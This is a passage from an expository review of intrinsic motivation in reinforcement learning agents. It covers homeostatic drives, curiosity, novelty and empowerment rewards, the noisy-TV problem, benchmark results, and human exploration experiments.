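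In some agents, a single network module did everything. In others, a module with memory estimated the agent's position, and a second module without memory used that estimate to judge or choose actions. Over 10,000 trials, agents whose critic, the part that judges actions, was divided this way reached near-perfect accuracy sooner. When the joystick suddenly moved them 1.5 or 2 times as fast, without retraining, the agent that also divided the part that chooses actions made the smallest errors, comparable to the monkeys'.

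So fast learning by a modular agent is not by itself evidence that having many motives helps. The comparison with the multiple-selves agents is loose, though, because their modules each handle a need, while the modules in this agent handle successive stages of one computation. The benefit of modules also depends on the task. The undivided agent had learned to weigh its sources of information differently, and it did better on some other tasks. To separate the effect of modules from the effect of many motives in the four-resource world, researchers could give a single network and a set of modules the same overall reward, then repeat the comparison with one reward per need.

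### Homeostatic agents since 2024

Recent work has moved from grid worlds to simulated bodies. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a four-legged agent with eight joints to keep two nutrients in balance by walking to red and blue food. Its main reward was the reduction in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set point. The researchers also added small penalties for bad posture and effort.

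They compared its diet with three patterns that biologists have found in animals offered only one, unbalanced food. Take an animal that wants 10 units each of carbohydrate and protein, but whose food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein:

| Pattern | Carbohydrate eaten | Protein eaten | When the animal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | As near as it can get to the target |
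| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | When the excess of one equals the shortage of the other |
| No interaction | 10 | 5 | When it has enough carbohydrate, whatever the protein |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward formula but different metabolisms. For example, the equal-distance pattern came from a body that could use a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also shifted the long-term diet predictably, which is useful for designing a robot's compromises. However, the study aimed to match animal behaviour and did not test whether needs reduce the experience required for learning.

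According to an overview by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, homeostatic agents can now learn from camera images, operate in continuous time and run on physical robots. In simulation, walking can emerge because an agent has to move to reach food. The overview also suggests a way to save data that few agents have used. An agent could start with a model of its own body, including how fast its energy drains and how a meal changes it, so that it could roughly predict when it would be hungry and would need experience only to learn about the outside world, such as where to find food.

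## Rewards an agent generates for itself

An agent that knows how fast its energy drains must still find food, and it gets no reward from hunger until it does. It can earn an intrinsic reward from the first step, before it finds any food. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it only from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

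Hunger would pass that test too, since a robot can read its own battery gauge. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards more sharply. They call a reward extrinsic if it is a fixed function of the state and the action, and intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of what happens next, and so can change as the agent learns. A charging pad gives a robot with a half-empty battery the same reward however much the robot has learned, so by this definition a drive such as hunger is extrinsic even though it comes from inside the robot. A reward for surprise is intrinsic because it shrinks as the robot's predictions improve.

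Potential-based reward shaping, described earlier, depends on the designer knowing which states are promising, and it cannot change which policy is best. An intrinsic reward doesn't require that knowledge, but it may change which policy is best. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that a badly weighted intrinsic reward can leave an agent doing worse than it would on the task reward alone.

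Random exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action, involves no reward. It treats all untried actions alike and gives the robot no reason to return to a new part of the yard, whereas an intrinsic reward for being there would give it one.

### Curiosity

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort 24 intrinsic rewards into three families, according to whether they measure the agent's predictions, the states it visits or its control over what happens. Curiosity concerns predictions. Its simplest form is the error of the world model,

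$$r = \lVert s' - f(s,a) \rVert^2,$$

where f(s, a) is the predicted next state and s′ the actual one. If the robot expects to slide 2 metres on a wet slab and slides 5, it gets a reward of 9.

An agent can also train several models and reward itself for their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. If five models predict slides of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the reward is 2, and if all five predict 3 metres, it is 0. The agent can calculate this reward without seeing the outcome, so it can compare slabs before driving onto any of them.

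Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

$$r = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

Here p(θ) is the robot's beliefs before the data D arrive, and p(θ | D) is its beliefs afterwards. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the robot thinks a gate is equally likely to be locked or open, pushing it once gives the robot 1 bit of information. If the robot was already 90% sure the gate was locked, and finds it locked, it gains only 0.15 bits.

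Keeping track of beliefs about a large neural network takes a lot of computing. A related reward that needs less is learning progress, the fall in prediction error from one version of the model to the next. If an update cuts the error on wet slabs from 9 to 4, the reward is 5. The agent stops receiving this reward when the model stops improving.

### Novelty

Novelty rewards depend on how rarely the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits so far, the reward can be 1/N(s), which is 1 for the first visit and 0.01 for the hundredth. Counting does not work with camera images, because a robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Many agents therefore turn each image into a short list of numbers and base the reward on its distance from the nearest lists in memory. A novelty reward can lead a robot to cross an empty car park even if it can perfectly predict what it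 will see there, whereas a curiosity reward based on prediction error would not.

An agent called Never Give Up multiplies two kinds of novelty. One compares the current state with earlier states from the same episode. The other comes from random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights, and does badly on unfamiliar inputs. A rarely visited room then pays well when the robot enters it, but not when the robot leaves and comes straight back. (Keller and colleagues count this agent under curiosity, since random network distillation involves a prediction error.)

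Belikov warns that if an agent rescales novelty within each batch of experience, it can keep collecting high rewards for small differences between increasingly similar runs.

### Control over outcomes

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \big[\,H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid s, A)\,\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many next states are possible. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. On a grid where the robot can move in four directions, an open cell has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves leave the robot where it is, so there are only three outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. On ice where every action sends the robot to a random neighbouring cell, there are four outcomes, but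 the action doesn't affect which one occurs, so the empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss control that takes several actions. Belikov gives the example of a device that shows 0 after the first of two choices. After the second, it shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. An agent that has forgotten its first choice can't predict the effect of its second, even though the two choices together control 1 bit.

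Skill discovery extends the idea to longer behaviours. In a well-known method, Diversity Is All You Need, the agent draws a random code z at the start of each run and acts on it throughout, while a classifier tries to guess the code from the states the agent visits. The main part of the reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z),$$

where q is the probability the classifier gives to the right code and p is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, the agent gets 2 bits when the classifier is certain and right, 0 when it can only guess at 25%, and −2.3 when it gives the right code just 5%. To earn the full reward, the agent has to learn four behaviours that lead to different places.

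Skill discovery alone doesn't make an agent seek empowerment, because it gives the agent no reason to look for states where it could do more. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's skills to score states by empowerment. The better a classifier can tell apart the skills the agent carries out from a given state, the higher the agent's empowerment there must be. The agent trains a second policy to seek high-scoring states, and in each episode it follows that policy first and then one of its skills. In a walled arena, a simulated ant walked to the middle, from which it could go in any direction.

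The designer still has to decide which outcomes count. When Ji and colleagues counted only the position of a ball, the ant went to the ball. In a survival game, they counted only the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its health might learn to lose it on purpose. Without such limits, an agent in a continuous world can score very highly by making tiny, pointless movements that a classifier can tell apart.

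### Keeping many futures open

Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, whether or not it uses them. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, an agent's only goal is to go through as wide a variety of actions and states as it can. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(w_a H(A \mid s_t) + w_s H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big].$$

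The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are and the second how unpredictable their results are, with a weight for each.

Suppose only the actions count, with a weight of 1. A robot that can always choose freely among four actions earns 2 bits per step, for a discounted total of 20 bits at γ = 0.9. A room with eight actions offers 3 bits per step, but if the robot's battery dies there after five steps, the total is only 12.3 bits, because the robot then has no choices left. The robot should therefore choose the room with four actions. It avoids death and looks for charge without a reward for either. In this account, food matters because it lets the agent keep exploring. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as an inversion of the usual picture, in which curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain rewards.

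In a simulation with food in the corners of four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agent roamed widely when it had energy to spare and otherwise went almost straight to the food. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) made the task harder by hiding whether a food source was full until an agent reached it. Their occupancy agent travelled back and forth between two sources. An agent seeking empowerment mostly stayed near one, where it had more control.

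### The noisy television

Suppose a screen in the yard shows static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the robot's next observation as

$$o' = g(s', a) + \varepsilon,$$

where g is the part a model can learn and ε is noise unrelated to how the yard works. More data reduces uncertainty about g (epistemic uncertainty) but never about ε (aleatoric uncertainty). A robot rewarded for prediction error cannot tell them apart, so it may sit in front of the screen for good. The same static affects other rewards differently:

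| Reward | Effect of the static |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays high for ever |
| Distance from remembered states | Stays high, because no two frames match |
| Random network distillation | Stays high until the agent has seen a great deal of static |
| Disagreement between models | High at first, then falls as the models settle on the same average |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero once the model has learned what static looks like on average |
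| Empowerment | Zero, because the robot's actions do not affect the picture |
| Maximum occupancy | Rises if unpredictable results count |

One remedy is to measure prediction error only in features that help the agent work out which action it has just taken. Static on a wall doesn't help a robot tell whether it turned left, so these features leave it out. The remedy is much less reliable when the robot can control the static, although Belikov calls it an easy workaround. When Hou and colleagues added an action that replaced the true observation with a random one, an agent using such features went from reaching 91% of states to 13%. This is probably because a random observation is strong evidence that the agent has just taken that action, so the features include it.

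Learning progress is a better reward here. Suppose successive updates cut the error on wet slabs from 8 to 4 to 2, while the error on static stays at 8. Rewarding prediction error increasingly favours the screen, but rewarding learning progress gives 4 and then 2 for the slabs and nothing for the screen. In Hou and colleagues' version, a second network predicts how large the previous model's error would have been, and the reward is that prediction minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. Comparing the current model with a saved copy of the old one would be simpler, but the difference could be negative by chance even when the model had learned something.

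Assuming simple bell-shaped noise and a few other conditions, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is always at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the relationship monotone, but these two results don't establish that, because a larger reward need not mean a larger gain. Learning progress also fails to reward an agent for working on problems that are still too hard for it. The agent makes no progress on them, so it gets no more reward than it would from static.

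Whether a reward for information gain fades depends on what the information is about. The robot learns nothing further from static about how the yard works, so a reward for learning the yard's rules fades. But an agent can also be rewarded for learning about the current state of the world. Belikov notes that each throw of a fair die provides about 2.6 bits of this information. An agent with this reward could therefore keep throwing dice forever.

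Rewarding an agent for empowerment doesn't trap it in front of static, but it can keep the agent occupied with something it has already mastered, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". For example, a dial with a hundred settings that a robot can select reliably gives it a reward of 6.6 bits per turn long after it has nothing left to learn from the dial.

### How much curiosity to add

When the agent also has a task, designers usually add the two rewards together:

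$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The coefficient β can determine whether the agent does its task. Suppose the robot at the fork can also stay and watch the screen, for an intrinsic reward of 1 per step. With γ at 0.9, watching forever is worth 10β and the long way to the pad is worth 7.29, so the robot gives up on the pad once β exceeds 0.73. With γ at 0.99, the values are 100β and 9.70, and the limit on β drops to about 0.1. A designer who tuned β for the first case could therefore get a robot that only watches the screen in the second. If β is too small, however, the robot may never find the pad.

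A fixed β is a preference weight like any other, so it does not give an agent mixed motivations in the strict sense.

The Atari agent Agent57 trains a set of policies with different amounts of curiosity and learns which to use. Nguyen and Nguyen let β, the weight on the curiosity reward, vary from state to state. A small network chooses a value between 0.1 and 2 for each state and is trained to increase the correlation between the weighted curiosity reward and the task reward that follows. Curiosity then counts for more in states where it has tended to come before success. The correlation takes little computation, but it does not establish that curiosity caused the success.

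They compared this with several fixed coefficients in five small grid worlds. In the four with keys or doors, the adaptive agent generally learned faster and more consistently. In the fifth, a large empty room, it had no clear advantage because the task reward was nearly always zero, so curiosity had nothing to correlate with. The method is therefore least useful before the first success, when an agent most needs curiosity. It also uses curiosity only as a means to the task reward, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants an agent to prepare for tasks that haven't been chosen yet.

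### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Plan2Explore, a design from 2020, avoids the sum altogether. Keller and colleagues used its basic recipe for all 24 of their intrinsic rewards:

1. The agent acts in the environment under an exploration policy and stores what it observes.
2. It trains a world model on the stored experience.
3. It imagines short sequences of actions inside the model, 15 steps long in this version, and scores them with the intrinsic reward. The scores train the exploration policy and its critic. In the original design, the score was disagreement between models.
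4. A second policy, with its own critic, practises the task in imagination and learns from predicted task rewards.

Since the agent never adds the two rewards, nobody has to set β. The agent can also plan a route to a place it expects to find informative, whereas an agent without a world model must first reach that place by chance. Keller and colleagues did not use the intrinsic reward to update the world model directly, so the reward affected the model only by changing what experience the agent collected.

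The task policy can be ready before the agent takes any steps in pursuit of the task, but it has to learn what the task rewards. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, a reward predictor learned this from task rewards that were recorded during exploration but never used by the exploration policy. The exploration steps therefore included task reward labels even though the task didn't influence them, which matters when counting task-directed data. Someone also has to decide when the agent should switch from exploring to pursuing the task, so a schedule partly replaces β.

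### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent can also practise reaching goals of its own. In LEXA, a related system from 2021, one policy explores to gather experience for a world model, and another learns to reach goals that the agent has imagined. Skill discovery alone may not teach this, since an agent can learn fifty distinguishable skills and still be unable to reach a particular place.

Belikov proposes a two-level version. The lower level begins without goals, and its reward is a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and variety. Later, the upper level starts to pick targets g in the agent's internal representation of its situation and holds each one for several steps. The lower level's reward is then the distance it has covered towards the target:

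$$r_t = d(z_t, g) - d(z_{t+1}, g)$$

Here z is the agent's current position in that representation. As with potential-based shaping, the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. It can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aims for the pad and ends up at the wall, it can store the run as a successful example of how to reach the wall. The upper level should learn which targets are reachable and informative. The representation has to leave out details that the lower level cannot control, or the upper level might set a particular pattern of static as a target.

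### Can intrinsic rewards correct one another?

Belikov argues in a research agenda that some intrinsic rewards can make up for the failures of others. In skill discovery, for example, an agent at the centre of a circle can make its skills perfectly distinguishable by taking one small step in a different direction for each. It then has no reason to go further. A novelty reward would push the skills outwards.

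A more elaborate example is an agent that draws. If its only reward is for control over pixels, it may fill the canvas with random dots. Belikov adds a reward for structure, which measures how well one part of the image predicts another. This is zero for random dots, and also for a canvas that is always blank, since there is nothing to predict. The agent might still draw the same checkerboard every time, so Belikov also rewards variety between images, and adds a penalty for pointless changes. The total reward is a weighted sum of these four terms, and someone has to choose the weights. Belikov accepts that the agent could still end up cycling through a limited set of pictures.

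Adding rewards together can also make the agent's incentives worse. In Belikov's comparison, prediction error corresponds to H(S′ | s, A), the same quantity that empowerment subtracts, so adding the two with equal weights leaves only H(S′ | s). The open grid cell then scores 2 bits (0 from prediction error and 2 from empowerment), and the ice also scores 2 bits (2 from prediction error and 0 from empowerment). The agent no longer has a reason to prefer a place it can control to one where its actions make no difference.

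Belikov doubts that better rewards alone can stop an agent from playing with the same toy indefinitely, and proposes changing the environment as well. Every action would use energy, and a low battery would make the agent's movements weak and erratic. Food would bring no reward, but an agent that seeks control would have to eat to keep it. Other agents might also disturb a favourite toy, but two agents could equally settle into exchanging arbitrary messages with predictable replies, which would give both high empowerment. Belikov proposes testing these ideas in a predator–prey world with toys and noisy screens, recording how much time agents spend on the toys and how well they maintain their energy. Belikov has not yet reported any results.

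## What experiments on self-generated rewards have found

Researchers have tested intrinsic rewards in two main ways. The agent either receives one as a bonus while it works on its task or explores freely before starting the task. With a bonus, every step counts as task-directed data, so the bonus has to save more steps than it uses within the run. Steps spent exploring freely don't count as task-directed data, but they do count towards the total.

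### Bonuses in Atari games

Early support for novelty bonuses came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a very hard game in which a player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to a door just to leave the first room. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave an agent a bonus based on estimates of how often it had visited each state. After 50 million frames, the agent had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus.

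Other bonuses followed, and researchers often tuned them on *Montezuma's Revenge* and tested them on a few similar games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same learning agent and trained each version for 200 million frames. Their baseline was the same agent with occasional random actions and no bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the baseline did poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The 2016 bonus reached 5,000, as good as the newer ones. But in five of six hard games the bonuses did no better than the baseline, and in easier games they usually lowered scores. The count-based bonus that had done so well in *Montezuma's Revenge* fell behind the baseline in every game in a second group except *Seaquest*.

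This result is unsurprising because β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, was fixed. Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on a game that rarely awards points, and the same bonus distracts the agent in a game that awards them constantly. In a fuller version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), they suggested that recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come more from changes in network architecture than from better exploration.

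### Exploring before the task

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set up a standard test of free exploration with three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent first explored for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks. They compared its score with an ordinary agent's score after training on the task for 2 million steps.

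With the best of eight intrinsic rewards, agents reached 40–70% of that score. They used a twentieth of the task-directed data but slightly more steps in total. When the agents could read their exact joint positions, a new agent that had not explored often did about as well after the same 100,000 steps. Exploration helped more with camera images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to interpret the images. In half of the comparisons, exploring for longer did not help or made the agent worse. Rewards for discovering skills did worst as a group.

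These agents had no world model. They started each task with a policy they had learned for exploring, and then had to unlearn much of it. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, used an agent with a world model and got near-optimal results on the same tasks from camera images. They also pointed out, as a weakness of the benchmark, that the environment is almost identical in the two phases, which makes the tasks easier for an agent that has already learned how the environment works.

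### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

By November 2026, Keller and colleagues had compared 24 intrinsic rewards in a single agent: nine for curiosity, four for novelty and eleven for control over outcomes. The agent was a version of DreamerV3, which learns its behaviour by training inside a world model.

The experiments also varied how the world model learns to compress what the agent observes into a short internal description. In one version, the model learns to reconstruct the observation from the description. In another, it learns to predict the encoded form of the next observation. In the third, it learns to match the description to the encoded form of the current observation, with a penalty for storing the same information twice.

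| Environment | Free exploration | Practice on the task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks with simulated bodies, from joint readings | 1 million steps | None | 100% of the score of an agent trained on the task |
| Craftax, from images | 5 million steps | None | 51% of that score |
| Craftax, from images | 5 million steps | 500,000 steps | 15.8 points, against 5.9 without exploration |

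Many of the 24 rewards reached the full score in the first row. Keller and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the task scores, so a full score doesn't mean that the agents mastered all 25 tasks. Craftax is a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, and some achievements, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. Curiosity worked best in Craftax too, and plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards. Many of the rewards for novelty and control gave no advantage over exploring with random actions.

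The rewards for control, which include skill discovery, beat random exploration in many cases on the simulated bodies but failed in Craftax. Keller and colleagues suspect they failed there because the agent has to estimate how well it can tell outcomes apart, which is hard with images. But their set-up also put skill discovery at a disadvantage, because the world model had no information about which skill the agent was using and the policy for the task could not use the skills afterwards. The test therefore measured only the usefulness of the experience collected with the skills. Some of the control rewards were also simplified. For example, one version of empowerment was calculated only one step ahead, without searching for the most informative mix of actions.

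The best way to build the world model depended on the reward and the environment. World models that reconstructed the observation worked best overall, especially with curiosity rewards and image observations, but in Craftax, control rewards did better with the other two versions of the model.

A third kind of test measured whether one period of exploration could serve several tasks. Agents explored for a million steps in an environment meant for learning to stand, and then had to stand, walk and run without any practice outside the world model. The best performed nearly as well as agents trained on each task. Results were less consistent for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. After a million steps of exploration, one curiosity reward led to a perfect success rate with the microwave, but none of the 24 rewards produced a policy that could handle the hinged cabinet, and only one produced a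 policy that succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

More elaborate rewards often did worse than simple ones. Averaged over nine settings with some practice on the task, plain prediction error improved the score by 17.7% of the task-trained level. Restricting prediction to features that reveal the agent's own actions, the remedy for static described earlier, reduced the gain to 12.8%, perhaps because these environments contain too little static for the remedy to be worth using. However, Never Give Up, which uses two kinds of novelty, gained 23.8%, compared with 20.1% for random network distillation alone. Proto-RL, a novelty reward, gained 25.8%, although its family ranked below curiosity overall.

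### What the agent saved

The agent that scored 15.8 points in Craftax had first explored with Never Give Up. It then needed 500,000 steps of training on the task, while an agent that had not explored needed about 3.11 million to reach the same score, 6.2 times as many. Including exploration, however, the first agent took 5.5 million steps, 77% more than the other. Keller and colleagues did not test a second task in Craftax, but if the same exploration saved as much on one, the totals would be 6 million steps with exploration and 6.22 million without. This agrees with the theory of reward-free learning, in which preparing for unknown tasks takes a lot of data and reduces the total only if the exploration is reused.

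In the tests with no practice, the agents used no task-directed data, but they still relied on task scores recorded during exploration. A game provides these scores automatically. If a person had to judge each step instead, a million steps of exploration would need up to a million judgements.

Practice inside the world model cannot always replace real experience. For the walker, more of this practice improved both its first attempts and its later learning. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 rounds of practice improved the first attempts but slowed later learning, and 500,000 rounds slowed it further without improving the first attempts. Keller and colleagues think the model had learned familiar situations well but the steps needed for further progress badly. A policy that practises too long in such a model becomes fixed on what the model has already learned.

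### Skills the agent can choose to use

Skill discovery looks more promising when the agent can use its skills for the task. In reinforcement learning, an **option** is a skill with a rule for when to stop, such as "go down the ladder until you reach the floor", which the agent can choose as if it were a single action. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent called Wayfarer that discovers its own options while it plays. It has three networks, which learn at the same time:

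1. The first network describes each screen with a short list of numbers, chosen to change slowly as the game goes on. If a narrow door connects two rooms, one number might be about −1 everywhere in the left room and +1 everywhere in the right, because the agent rarely crosses.
2. The second network learns two options for each number. One earns a reward for raising the number and the other for lowering it. Wandering around a room then earns almost nothing, but going through the door earns 2.
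3. The third network learns from the game's score when to take an ordinary action and when to start an option.

The options take the agent to new places, and what it sees there improves the numbers, which then define better options. Because the score and the intrinsic rewards train different networks, nobody has to choose a β.

Slowly changing numbers can mislead an agent, much as static can. For example, a countdown clock changes slowly, so an option tied to it could earn its reward just by waiting. Wayfarer's first network therefore also favours features that reveal the agent's own actions, as the remedy for static does.

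Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games in which progress had been slow, with 200 million frames per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It beat two standard agents, Rainbow and IQN, and did about as well as DreamerV3, which collects its data from several copies of the game at once. People did at least as well as every agent in five of the ten games. No agent got a positive score in *Pitfall!*, though Wayfarer had learned options that crossed a deadly puddle and jumped over holes.

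In a shorter test of 100 million frames, Lintunen and Machado removed the options and kept the rest of the agent. The full agent's median score was 2.5 times that of the agent without options, and its mean score was 1.2 times as high. The size of the benefit is rather uncertain because these ratios differ so much and there were only three runs per game. But both agents trained on the same number of frames, all with access to the score, so the gain did not come from extra training without the score. This is better evidence than the Craftax result that an agent's own rewards can reduce the total experience it needs.

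A third version of the agent used options only to explore and did not learn their value. It did well in the games that are hardest to explore but worse over the whole set, so options seem to help with more than exploration. To reach the key in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent needs about 70 correct ordinary actions but only a handful of options, so it has fewer decisions to connect with the reward.

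Some options also worked in places the agent had never been. After 0.4% of its training, when Wayfarer had seen only the first room, one option went right and down ladders and another went left along ropes. Both behaved the same way in unfamiliar rooms and avoided the skulls that kill the player. Lintunen and Machado offer these cases as anecdotal evidence, but an agent learning from modest data would need this sort of reuse.

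### The alarm and the display

An agent can score well on later tasks without having gathered the most informative experience available to it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) looked at what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings.

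When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays blank. In play mode, the machine never reports this, but its display shows digits and colours that depend partly on which button the agent presses and partly on chance. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can't learn anything from watching it. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

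Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by asking whether the observations from one could be used to reproduce those from the other. An agent that chose inspection can produce a realistic record of play by simulating the display and copying in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that chose play cannot reproduce the inspection report, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later. In the worst case, the agent can only guess and will be wrong half the time. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative.

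Several common rewards nevertheless favour play. One is a novelty reward of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same signal. Over 64 steps, an agent in inspection mode earns at most about 16 because it sees the blank signal nearly every time, while an agent in play mode sees varied signals and can earn about 23.

| Reward | Mode chosen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
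| Novelty, from counts | Play | Any fixed run of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise, from prediction | Play | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Any discount factor below 1, or the average over unlimited time |
| Information gain | Inspection | Any fixed run, or any discount factor below 1 |
| Total change in beliefs | Inspection | Any discount factor below 1, or the total over unlimited time |

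Information gain loses its advantage if the agent adds up its rewards over unlimited time without discounting. Suppose the agent thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or never ring, and half as likely to ring at each step as at the step before. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits. Inspection removes one bit immediately, on average, and listening gradually removes the rest. An agent that only listens also gains 2 bits on average, but later. The totals are the same, so only discounting or a deadline makes the agent choose inspection.

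The tie also shows how strict the comparison is. After ten silent signals, an agent in play mode should put the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand. That estimate would be good enough for most purposes, although an agent that had chosen inspection would have known the answer from the start.

Rewarding the total change in beliefs works for the alarm but fails in a second example. One action reveals four hidden yes-or-no facts at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Before either action, the agent considers all 16 possibilities equally likely. If its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total. Information gain ranks the actions correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly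 more informative policy always has a higher total information gain, without discounting, when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some chance.

They also built small separate examples for other rewards. The best policies took the informative reading only a third of the time under the maximum occupancy principle, and at most half the time under Diversity Is All You Need, the skill-discovery method. They propose instead scoring a policy directly by how well its observations can reproduce those of every other policy. This score always favours the more informative of two policies, but no algorithm can compute it in general. On 22 small sets of possible worlds, a simplified version beat a close relative of information gain on 18 and tied on two. An earlier benchmark of theirs had shown no wins.

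These results apply to perfect maximisers, and the choice in the alarm example is permanent. Rewarding prediction error worked well in Craftax even though rewarding surprise fails in the alarm example, presumably because most of what is hard to predict in Craftax is also worth learning. The alarm example matters most where an agent can find endless variety without learning anything from it.

### What people explore for

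Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, put people in a similar position. Participants saw an image above three discs, and clicking a disc brought up another image. Six correct clicks led from the first image to a prize, and wrong ones could lead into a trap. At the fourth image, one disc led to a group of 50 images that contained no prizes and appeared in random order. People could keep clicking through them for as long as they liked.

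The participants knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize of any value five times. Without telling them, Modirshanechi and colleagues arranged for each person to find the same prize every time. Those who got 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one, while those who got 4 francs had none.

The 2-franc group searched longest, spent the most time among the random images and searched just as long in the last round as in the second. An agent that seeks information would have stopped seeking out the images once it had learned that they were random. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to them. Participants generally knew the layout, and 30 of the 57 whose data Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize.

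Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to the clicks. One learned only from money. Each of the other three also had a second value function, for novelty, surprise or information gain, and combined the two when choosing a disc, with weights that depended on the prize the person had already found. The novelty model fit most participants best, and the information-gain model came second. By the fifth round, the novelty model correctly predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% by chance. It has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers regard it as a summary of the data rather than a theory of how people think. If it is roughly right, novelty-seeking may have helped people find their first prize but then led them to make many unnecessary clicks.

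Other tasks have brought out other motives. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier experiment, also found that novelty best explained how people searched for a reward, but adds that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people freely explore sequences of events with no prize to find. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and both expected learning progress and novelty influenced where they went next.

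A simulation study, *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025), suggests why a learner might benefit from more than one of these motives. It compared agents with six different intrinsic rewards in many small environments, measuring how quickly each agent found every state, how accurate its world model became and how evenly it kept visiting the whole environment. Information gain was nearly always best for the first two measures and novelty for the third, though the order of the other rewards varied widely with the environment. An agent that combined novelty with information gain came close to the best result on all three measures, and was also very good at collecting external rewards. Visiting everywhere evenly matters when the environment changes, because an agent that has finished learning about a place may otherwise never return to find that food has appeared there.

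## Innate drives that attach to learned concepts

A hunger drive can respond to the level of a substance in the blood, and a novelty reward needs only a memory of earlier images. The shame that Marblestone expected to feel at the thought of LeCun listening is harder to explain, because no sensor in the body detects a respected colleague's disappointment.

A brain forms its concept of LeCun from experience, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent him, and cannot connect them to a shame response. For the brain to learn the connection, it would need a signal that shows when the connection is right, and the origin of that signal would also need explaining. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, calls this a symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Marblestone takes his answer from Byrnes.

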